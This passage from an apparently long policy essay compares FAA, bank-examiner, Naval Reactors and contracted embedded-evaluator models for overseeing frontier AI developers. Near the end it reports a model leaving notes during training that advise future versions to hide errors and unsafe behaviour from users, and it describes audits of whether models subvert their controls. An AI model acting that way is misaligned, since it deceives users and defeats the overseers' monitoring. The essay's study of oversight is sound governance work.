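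The accident also interrupted the FAA's first attempt to return the authority. Officials had begun the process in August 2023, the same month the damaged fuselage left Wichita, and senior managers had not yet approved the return when the plug blew out. The FAA then limited 737 production to 38 aircraft a month. According to Airways (2026), the FAA later raised the limit to 42.

| Date | What the FAA did |
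|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Took over certificates for the 787; extended Boeing's ODA for three years |
| August 2023 | Officials asked their superiors to return the authority to Boeing |
| January 2024 | Capped 737 production after the door plug blew out |
| June 2025 | Renewed Boeing's ODA for another three years |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft, in alternating weeks |
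| 20 July 2026 | Let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA renewed the ODA before the September 2025 deadline for setting measurable criteria for returning the certificates. Senator Cantwell had objected to this sequence in April, when she asked whether Boeing had met the conditions from 2022. In February 2026, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said Boeing still needed to do more before regaining its full authority. Five months later, the FAA (2026) returned that authority, citing eight months in which its own sign-offs and Boeing's had produced comparable quality findings.

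### Why the FAA wants inspectors inside production

Bedford has described a longer-term plan to let manufacturers do more of the final checks and place government staff deeper inside the factories, instead of having them "signing off at the end". The FAA argues that its inspectors can then find risks earlier in manufacturing, for instance by checking that mechanics are building to the approved design.

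The door plug failure is a strong argument for putting FAA inspectors on the factory floor. Someone there can ask why a job has no record and see whether the same kind of mistake keeps happening. This moves the FAA somewhat closer to the NRC's model, although FAA inspectors look mainly at how Boeing builds aircraft, while an NRC resident inspector follows the operation of a single plant.

Inspectors who give up the final signature, however, can no longer refuse to release an aircraft. On the assembly line, they have to report a problem or persuade someone to stop work.

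Factory inspectors would also have done little about MCAS. Even if Boeing's mechanics had built every MAX to the approved drawings, the software would still have relied on one sensor. To catch that, the FAA needed people in the design meetings of 2013 and the flight-test programme of 2016, with the expertise to question the four-second assumption and a duty to report what they found to the engineers deciding what to delegate. An AI developer would need both kinds of oversight. Someone watching daily operations might notice that a team had switched off monitoring to finish a job, but only someone in the planning meetings would notice that the monitoring had never covered the new model's tools.

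## The view that standing teams of examiners fit best, as in banking

Bank examiners spend much of their time on questions such as how managers reached a decision and what they assumed, the kind the FAA asked too late about MCAS. They have no control room to watch and usually no finished product to approve, but they can press a bank to change practices that worry them, even legal ones. Some writers on AI policy think this approach suits AI developers better than resident inspection does.

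### How a standing team works

The Federal Reserve gives its closest attention to eight banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. In 2014 it had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of them, according to Bennett. The OCC, which supervises the national banks inside these groups, tends to keep its examiners in the banks' own offices, while UK regulators mostly don't.

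The law lets examiners demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They can also require employees to discuss business only on company email and phones, so that there is a record. Large banks send in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team spends most of its time on these.

An in-depth examination by the team can also occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), because examiners have to request information, argue about what it means and document every conclusion. An AI developer might replace the model being examined before the review ended.

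Bennett takes an example of a typical supervisor's question from an account of supervisors' daily work by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) explains that the New York Fed economists distinguish "hard" information, which a rule can specify and both sides can verify, from the "soft" information that supervisors pick up by watching and asking. An examiner can learn a lot from a manager who has no good answer to such a question, though a bank can't satisfy a regulation by sounding thoughtful.

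In horizontal examinations, supervisors review the same practice at several banks at once. They used these more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that teams studying one bank at a time had missed risks that arose between banks. The comparisons also help a team that knows only its own bank notice when that bank is unusual.

Examiners then rate the bank, usually once a year. The main scale, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk, each scored from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but a poorly rated bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers. Its parent group can't meet the legal test for owning an investment bank unless the bank's overall rating is 1 or 2.

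Examiners can send a bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice telling it to correct a particular problem. An MRA carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank does nothing, the examiners can take this into account in its rating or escalate to formal action.

These intermediate steps took a century to develop. After 1863 the OCC could close a national bank that broke the law but had few other threats, and it often overlooked violations because closure would have done more harm. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added fines. The agencies can also delay a merger, which Tarullo thinks makes banks much more diligent about old complaints. An embedded evaluator whose only serious option is to leave and say so publicly is in a similar position to the early OCC.

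### Why banks need examiners as well as rules

Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after 2008 and now teaches at Harvard, starts from the premise that nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney. Regulators therefore have to set limits on things they can measure, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans, and hope that these track the risk.

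Banks then adapt to the limits. Under an early version of the capital rules, a bank needed no capital against a promise to lend for up to one year, but needed some for a longer promise. Many promises soon lasted just under a year. The banks were obeying the rule while taking more risk than its authors had expected, and supervisors inside the system noticed. Tarullo thinks that, now that banks have so many rules, the proper job of examiners is to notice when a bank complies with a rule but defeats its purpose.

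AI developers would present the same problem. If strict requirements applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers would have a reason to train just below it. An overseer who could ask why a training run had stopped where it did would be much more likely to notice this than one who received only the total computing power used.

### The argument for AI developers

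Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Under the proposal, a law would forbid developers from, for example, training a model above a computing threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more when concerned and observe internal meetings. At first, they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

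Wills argues that this would let a government learn about speculative risks without writing rigid rules too early. Supervisors would also learn about a company's unannounced capabilities and how it used its own models. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation could work and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

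Bennett builds on Wills's argument. Of his reasons for continuous supervision (gaming, complexity, speed, high stakes and the small number of companies), he is least sure about gaming. Banks have a long history of it, but beyond the amount of money involved, he doesn't know what makes an industry prone to it or whether AI is. He also warns that banks and nuclear plants may have ended up with continuous supervision partly for political reasons, so their use of it doesn't prove that it works.

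Bennett cares more about access and discretion than about basing supervisors at a developer's offices. He would have them start by auditing how the developer manages risk and investigate further when necessary, for instance by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. Supervisors would want whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, including logs, chains of thought and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Bennett doubts that they would care about training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. This seems too confident, because Leicht and Apollo Research both trace serious risks to what happens during training.

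Bennett's biggest reservation is that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to a bank's value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervisors, since good rules would be even harder to write. He is probably right about the rules, but without agreed measures, supervisors will also find it harder to win an argument with a developer, and outsiders will find it harder to judge the supervisors' work.

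*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines government examination of developers with checks by accredited private verifiers. Developers would choose some verifiers and the government would assign others. Developers would also file quarterly disclosures on how far they had automated their own AI research, somewhat like the reports banks send to examiners.

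### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served start-ups and technology companies, quadrupled in size in a few years, under Federal Reserve supervision throughout. It collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own performance within weeks and, unusually, published many of its confidential letters to the bank.

Tarullo reports Federal Reserve figures showing that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% for the whole industry. Customers with uninsured money have every reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of their money into government-backed bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, a measure of how sharply their value falls when interest rates rise. Rates rose very quickly in 2022. The rules let SVB leave out losses on bonds it hadn't sold, so it reported $15 billion of equity at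 the end of the year. At market prices, its equity would have been negative $3 billion.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of its bonds and needed more capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. Supervisors could do very little in those two days, but they had already had more than a year of warnings.

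| What the examiners could see | What they did |
|---|---|
| Deposits that were overwhelmingly uninsured and came mostly from one industry | Looked at the bank's process for managing liquidity, and hardly at how exposed it already was |
| Long-dated bonds losing value as rates rose | Apparently took comfort from the bonds' high credit quality |
| Too little cash in July 2022 to meet a required 30-day buffer | Seem to have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real |
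| Bad results from the bank's risk models, after which the bank changed the models' assumptions | Took no quick or tough action |

Examiners found problems with SVB's liquidity management but were slow to send MRAs and lower ratings, which fits the common view that they saw the bank's problems and didn't force it to fix them. But the published records don't suggest that they understood how much danger its bonds posed. A model that Federal Reserve staff used in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem, and nobody seems to have followed it up.

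The July 2022 shortfall is the most worrying of these failures, because examiners had a specific rule to cite and still didn't act. Continuous access was supposed to give them the confidence to reject a weak explanation, as the resident inspectors did at Oconee.

### Why nobody forced the bank to change

A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong. The published reviews don't settle whether the examiners in San Francisco were too patient or their superiors demanded too much proof before letting them act, and Tarullo finds signs of both. The reviews record little of what supervisors said to each other, so an examiner may have raised the right concern and lost the argument without the reviews showing it.

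Others put more of the blame on the rules. For most of its history, SVB was too small to face the standard liquidity requirement, and only the largest banks had to count losses on unsold bonds against their capital. Stricter rules would probably have forced SVB to act earlier. But weak rules don't excuse the examiners, who are there largely because a bank can be in danger while it complies with the rules.

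Expertise was also a problem. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the examiners assigned to SVB when it was a smaller regional bank lacked the expertise to supervise it as it grew rapidly. At Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, the FDIC had trouble filling its examination team. AI developers also grow quickly, and a team that understood a company's products two years ago might not understand its current ones.

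Tarullo's most interesting explanation concerns examiners' careers. Agency leaders can't watch what each team does, so they issue priorities, and these accumulate into a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, while one who neglects it to pursue an unfamiliar concern may annoy superiors right away to guard against a bank failure that probably wouldn't happen anyway. The bank may also stop listening to an examiner if it learns that the agency no longer supports them. Leaders who want tougher supervision therefore add items to the list, which leaves examiners less time to notice anything that isn't on it. Tarullo finds this more convincing than the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job.

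The same thing could easily happen to embedded evaluators, especially if they have to report on a fixed list of dangerous capabilities every month. One remedy is to give them protected time with no assigned topic. Another, which GAO has suggested for banks, is a clear process for escalating concerns. Tarullo thinks this process should name the officials involved and set deadlines for their decisions. AI developers could adopt it immediately, and although it wouldn't make anyone braver, it would show who had failed to act on a warning.

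SVB wasn't one of the eight groups that receive the fullest supervision. The teams that examine those groups share their findings through committees that include economists and market specialists, and examiners can raise a tentative concern with colleagues before committing to it. Tarullo thinks this arrangement is better placed to discover new risks, but it would cost too much to extend to thousands of banks. A government could afford it for every frontier AI developer, since there are only a handful. Tarullo heard from people in the programme that it had become rigid, and he can't say how well it has worked.

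Bank failures are an incomplete measure of supervision, because a bank that examiners saved by persuading it to change course looks like any other healthy bank. Still, Tarullo concludes that failures like SVB's will recur under the present system, even when the agencies' leaders want strict supervision.

### Bank supervision since 2025

The agencies' current leaders, appointed by President Trump, want narrower supervision. They say examiners have become too preoccupied with process, and they are carrying out the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since the 2008 crisis, according to Reuters' *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026).

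| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) propose limiting "unsafe" practices and MRAs mainly to matters likely to do material financial harm |
| November 2025 | The Federal Reserve changes its ratings so that a large bank can count as well managed despite deficient governance and controls |
| April 2026 | The Federal Reserve requires specific approval for every horizontal examination |
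| May 2026 | Regulators propose an overhaul of the confidential rating system |

The Federal Reserve didn't join the October proposal but has aligned its own supervision with it. Tarullo still described the rule as a proposal in July 2026. The Federal Reserve has also announced plans to cut its regulation and supervision staff by about 30%, and experienced people have already left, Schroeder reported. Sources told Anand and Nguyen that layoffs and a hiring freeze have forced supervisors at some agencies to cut back on examinations. According to Orrick's *Prudential regulators outline oversight reforms in Senate banking committee hearing* (2026), the FDIC's chairman told senators in February 2026 that the agency is easing examinations for well-rated community banks and creating an independent office for appeals.

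The SVB case gives the reformers some support. The bank's examiners spent too much time on how it managed risk and too little on the risk itself, and Tarullo concedes that examiners sometimes pester banks about minor procedures. But SVB's examiners were slow to make written demands, and the new rules would make that problem worse, because a bank could also dispute whether an issue meets the test of material financial harm. Under the new ratings, a bank like SVB, with capital well above the minimum, might have counted as well managed even while it had no chief risk officer.

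The NRC also cut its inspections in 2026, but its commissioners published their votes and objections, and anyone could compare the inspection hours. Bank supervision depends so much on private judgement that leaders can relax it by telling staff to ease off, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". Banks can complain to the agency or to Congress if they think an examiner is too strict, but the public has no way to find out when one is too lenient. Wills presents discretion as a way to scale oversight up quickly if AI becomes more dangerous, but it also lets leaders scale oversight down just as quickly and with less notice.

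Political pressure usually favors leniency while business is good. In 2006, regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed within a few years, many after heavy losses on such loans. AI supervisors would face similar complaints whenever they delayed a popular product, and they would probably have less public support than bank examiners get after a crisis.

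This pressure became harder to resist in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the heads of one independent agency. Tarullo expects the reasoning to reach the OCC and FDIC, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve. A writer in Lawfare sees an advantage in a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision, because the president couldn't remove its board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers.

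## The view that one technical authority should run oversight from within, as in the US naval reactor programme

Bank examiners can press a bank about a decision, but the bank still makes it. At Naval Reactors, the government makes the important technical decisions itself, so its representatives at shipyards and laboratories rarely have to argue that a standard is reasonable. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* notes that the Navy kept building reactors and running them safely while the civilian industry stagnated, and largely attributes this to an office that had the technical competence and authority to oversee the work.

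### One director for two departments

Hyman Rickover founded the naval reactors office and ran it for more than thirty years. Explaining its design to a House subcommittee in May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that nuclear power needed "total responsibility" in one person (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He thought the programme would fail if one official ran it for the Navy and another for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the laboratories, or if separate officials handled research, construction, training and repair. When several people share responsibility, he said, each can blame the next. He therefore pushed for a single position covering both the Navy's and the Commission's work.

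Rickover told the subcommittee that Congress had supported him throughout, but that support from the Navy and the Defense Department had been less consistent. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes him as "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry".

President Reagan wrote the arrangement into Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover's time in charge ended. The order, as published by the Reagan Library (1982), puts the same person at the head of a unit in each department. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, but can be a civilian. The term is eight years, and the two departments' secretaries must agree to shorten or extend it, so the Navy Secretary can't dismiss the director alone.

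The director's responsibilities run from research and design to the disposal of old reactors, and include supervising the laboratories, helping to choose and train the people who run the reactors, and setting and enforcing safety standards. According to the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons within the Energy Department, and has direct access to the Energy Secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the executive order governing the programme remains in force until changed by law, so a president would need Congress to split up the office.

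### How headquarters keeps watch

In 1979 the programme had 153 reactors, including those on 127 ships. Westinghouse and General Electric ran its two main laboratories, and more than 1,300 companies made equipment for it. Rickover kept field offices at the work sites. Their staff had to pass an examination showing they knew enough to monitor the work, and they belonged to headquarters rather than to the site.

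They were also only one of his sources. Rickover had people in different positions report to him directly, so a problem that one of them overlooked or played down might still reach him through another.

| Who reported to the director | What they reported | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Field office staff, some of the contractors' own managers, a separate evaluation team and the senior naval officer at each training reactor | Problems they had seen and what people were doing about them | Weekly |
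| Captains of nuclear-powered ships | Problems with the reactor plant, and all recent training | Periodically |
| Captains and the managers of training reactors | Any malfunction, operating difficulty or departure from procedure | After each incident |
| Boards of officers who examined the ships | A grade, and whether the ship was improving | After each examination |

Rickover said he read every incident report. His staff also looked for trends, and he said investigating apparently trivial failures had often prevented worse ones. The captains' letters listed who attended each training session and how they did on the tests. If the training looked inadequate, headquarters telephoned the captain, or sometimes his superior.

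Field staff also carried out "monitor watches", in which someone who knew the work observed it. Rickover wanted each watch to last at least two hours, because by then the crew had grown used to the inspector and behaved normally. He particularly wanted watches done at night. They cost much less than permanent night inspectors, which the NRC decided against at civilian plants.

When a shipyard was finishing a new submarine, the crew operated the reactor plant's equipment during testing while qualified engineers, some from the Energy Department, watched. Four to six weeks before the reactor first started, a team of at least four people from headquarters spent several days interviewing the crew, observing drills and inspecting the ship. The team leader recommended a pass or a fail to Rickover, who approved the result. Just before the start, the official in charge of the construction had to ask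 permission by naval message, and Rickover personally decided whether the reactor could go critical (sustain a nuclear chain reaction) for the first time. He then went on the ship's first sea trials.

The director's approval therefore came before the dangerous activity began. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to get permission before they first connect a new model to their own code and computers, as well as before public release.

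Naval Reactors also controlled who could operate the machinery. New operators spent six months studying theory and six months at a working reactor on land. Rickover refused to train beginners on simulators, because an instructor could undo any mistake by moving a switch back. Each student needed about a thousand signatures from instructors. An officer also had to pass a final watch before three judges, one of them from the field office, and one failing grade was enough to fail. About 12% of officers and 20% of enlisted sailors failed the academic part of the year.

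### The case for a central authority

This design directly addresses the failure of FAA offices to share what they knew about MCAS, which contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. At Naval Reactors, the staff who approved a reactor's design also approved the training for it. Rickover said he had arranged this so that nobody who misunderstood the programme's goals could lower the standards.

Headquarters staff also stayed for a long time, and in 1979 about a quarter of the engineers there had been in the programme for more than twenty years. Rickover preferred to turn good engineers into managers, and he ridiculed the idea that someone with a management degree could run any technical programme. A regulator whose staff move every few years will struggle to build the same knowledge.

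An authority that writes its own requirements can make them demanding. Rickover's engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances rather than average or probable ones. They also designed reactors to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operators, whereas Boeing counted on pilots to react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. AI developers might find worst-case design easier to copy than the NRC's risk calculations, because an evaluator can describe a plausible worst case long before anyone can calculate its probability.

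Rickover used his authority against his own customer, the Navy. Its designers wanted smaller, lighter ships, and people often pressed him to reduce the radiation shielding. He refused, having calculated that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only 2% lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. He also said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay.

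Having one person in charge also makes it easier to assign blame. The published reviews of Silicon Valley Bank's failure could not establish which supervisors were at fault, but at Naval Reactors the director received the reports and approved the results.

Central control also lets government staff examine secret work closely. Training material was classified, so students had to do their homework on site, but the overseers could see the material because they worked inside the programme. The public received annual figures on radioactive discharges and workers' exposure. Workers' total exposure in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear-powered ships had nearly doubled. An AI developer could similarly show government overseers its training methods without publishing them, provided it trusted the government to keep them secret.

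Supporters rely most on the operating record. By May 1979, according to Rickover, the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had travelled over 40 million miles and accumulated more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). He said that in the 26 years since the first land-based prototype began operating, no naval reactor had had an accident or released enough radioactivity to affect the environment significantly. Clare (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power*, notes that nuclear power has driven American submarines for over 70 years.

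### What the record leaves open

The 1979 figures are impressive, but they came from the man responsible for the programme, and 1,800 reactor-years is a fairly small sample for rare accidents. Even with no accidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 per reactor-year, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by 1,800, at 95% confidence). That rate would be too high for a large fleet, though a longer record without accidents would lower the limit.

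It is also hard to say how much of the record is due to oversight. The Navy has no similar fleet of reactors under a different system for comparison. Civilian plants are a poor substitute, as Rickover warned the subcommittee, because they have different designs, owners and operators. Naval reactors must survive battle damage and rapid changes in power, so their designers build in large safety margins. Naval crews are carefully selected and under military discipline. A programme with the same engineering but weaker oversight might have done almost as well.

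Rickover would have rejected separating these causes. He told the subcommittee about an admiral who had asked him for a copy of one procedure, hoping it would fix the engineering problems on the admiral's conventionally powered ships, but it didn't. Rickover thought each part of his system depended on the others. He may well have been right, but that interdependence makes the system harder to test.

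Combining the customer, the designer and the regulator in one office creates a conflict of interest, because the director has to deliver working warships and also decide whether they are safe. Rickover handled it by being stubborn, but a more accommodating director with the same powers could approve thinner shielding. There were some checks from outside his office. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the safety of the ships' operation, and from 1967 the Navy had its own examining boards, which conducted over 180 examinations a year by 1979. But the boards consisted of officers trained in Rickover's programme, and the executive order gives the director the power to set and enforce standards.

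Outsiders see very little of Naval Reactors' internal oversight. Anyone can read the NRC's inspection reports on a civilian plant and judge whether the inspectors are too lenient. Naval Reactors publishes radiation figures, but technical disputes, such as one over a submarine's cooling system, stay secret for good military reasons. If headquarters became complacent, people outside the programme would probably be slow to find out.

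Naval Reactors has had failures. In 2014 the Navy found that sailors had cheated on examinations at its nuclear training site in South Carolina. In 1979, Rickover's controls included embossed signatures to prevent forgery and limits on reusing examination questions. Each field office also had an officer whose main job was to review training and who wrote to the director every week. If similar controls still existed, they failed in training, which Rickover considered at least as important as any other area. The cheating doesn't prove that the reactors were unsafe, but it suggests that people inside a demanding system can learn to meet its requirements on paper without achieving its purpose.

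### Residents who can only advise

By contrast, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, stations resident inspectors at some of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The law that governs the Board excludes the naval reactor programme.

According to the DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors*, the residents gather information, review particular safety topics and brief the Board. They often resolve problems by giving informal feedback to site staff, and they share good practices as well as criticisms with the Energy Department's local managers. The Board can make recommendations to the Energy Secretary, but neither it nor its residents can give a site orders.

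A Board resident is independent of the department that runs the site, while a Naval Reactors representative works for the office responsible for the project. But Naval Reactors headquarters can stop the work if a contractor ignores its representative's objection, whereas the Board has to persuade the department to act. Embedded evaluators at AI developers are currently more like the Board's residents, though no law guarantees their access and no public body takes up their concerns.

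### What the model would require for AI

War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* argues that the Navy has no organisation accountable for putting AI into its combat systems the way Naval Reactors was for nuclear power. It compares the two technologies because both have many uses, and notes that Rickover's programme put nuclear power into practice in under eight years. The model fits this case quite well because the Navy would be buying the systems and could refuse any it didn't trust.

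The naval reactor model fits commercial AI developers much less well. Naval Reactors can give detailed orders because the government owns the ships, oversees the laboratories and buys the equipment. A frontier AI developer has millions of other customers and designs its own products. To get similar control, the government would have to take over frontier development, become its dominant customer, or pass a law letting officials approve a private company's engineering decisions. Only the last option would leave the companies independent, and it would go much further than any power the NRC uses at a normally performing plant.

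*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at every kind of mental work. It recommends that the project's board set firm limits on how much authority AI systems have in research, and that oversight increase as those systems speed up the research. If the government controlled the project, a technical authority like Naval Reactors could enforce these limits. But the government might also be racing another country, and its safety office would then face the pressure Rickover faced over shielding, probably with much less certainty about the consequences of giving in.

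The lack of AI safety standards is a smaller obstacle than it seems. When Rickover's engineers began designing naval reactors in the late 1940s, no standards or design codes existed, so the programme had to develop them, which it could do because its own people were doing the engineering. They also chose familiar materials, including ordinary water as the coolant, and rejected proposals for smaller and cheaper reactors that sacrificed safety margins. Most AI expertise is inside companies that compete to build more capable models, so a new government office would have to hire many of their engineers before it could write comparable rules.

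AI developers could still adopt parts of the reporting system voluntarily. A contract could require a developer to report every departure from its safety procedures to an evaluator, and require the developer's managers and the embedded evaluators to write separately each week to someone outside the company. Rickover would probably have likened this to the admiral's request for a single procedure. But separate reports would at least make it harder for one manager to hide a problem, even if the recipient had no power to stop the work.

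## The view that contracted outside evaluators are enough

Naval Reactors can place its people with contractors because the government buys the ships. The evaluators who began entering AI developers in autumn 2026 did so by agreement with the companies. Each developer chooses whom to admit, the two sides negotiate what the evaluators may see, and the evaluators report within those terms. The federal government has so far asked for little more.

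Few evaluators would say that contracted outside evaluation is enough permanently. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce writes that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public accountability. Supporters of contracts usually claim only that they are enough for now, and that the terms will improve as both sides learn.

### What the companies promised in September

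On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

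Taken literally, this is a lot of access, because an engineer at an AI developer can usually search the internal message channels, look up who changed a piece of code and ask that person why, without first getting management's approval.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. This is a much smaller promise than a promise to give evaluators employee-like access. A company could probably keep it by hiring one firm to review its safety practices once a year.

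Between the two events, researchers at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, published a more detailed proposal for embedding, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends that developers start assessments of at least three subjects immediately: how they monitor their own AI agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned (pursue the goals their developers intended). It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

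### Accenture at Anthropic

In mid-September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The evaluators are supposed to have employee-like access, which would be more than any of OpenAI's assessors have. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

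Accenture may have a conflict of interest because it does business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group that encourages other firms to adopt Anthropic's tools. A damaging report on Anthropic's models could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. When NPR asked about the possible conflict, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

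A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This is probably the letter that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed in September, described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Those signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to admit several groups, each with the same access as the developer's own safety staff.

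Anthropic also works with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text. The assessment was fairly narrow. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and it stated that the summary did not cover alignment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on each assessment's needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's examples included source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

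The most detailed terms are those for Apollo Research and Transluce.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| **Subject** | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
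| **Models and records** | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents |
| **Staff they may speak to** | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| **Publication** | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material | One report, with similar redactions and no results on internal-only models |

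Apollo Research defines subversion as a model trying to weaken the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI has already seen something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will examine four claims:

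1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

Apollo Research sees checking specific claims and reporting publicly on each as central to an outside evaluator's job. It helps that the claims can be tested against evidence, since one clear case of attempted subversion would disprove the third. Apollo had already argued for "training-run assessments", in which a third party studies a model's intermediate versions, its training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

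METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run and access that OpenAI has agreed to. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

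Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. This help may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is acting more as a consultant than as an overseer.

The nonprofits limit their financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR also declines payment for its risk assessments and takes only access and model usage from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

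### The case for relying on contracts

The best argument for contracted evaluators is speed. Nuclear regulators took about seven years to go from their first trial of resident inspectors to having one at every operating plant. OpenAI signed its agreements about two months after Altman's pledge, and Transluce expected to start work a few weeks later. If the most dangerous period is the next few years, evaluators with limited access now may be more useful than inspectors with full powers in 2031.

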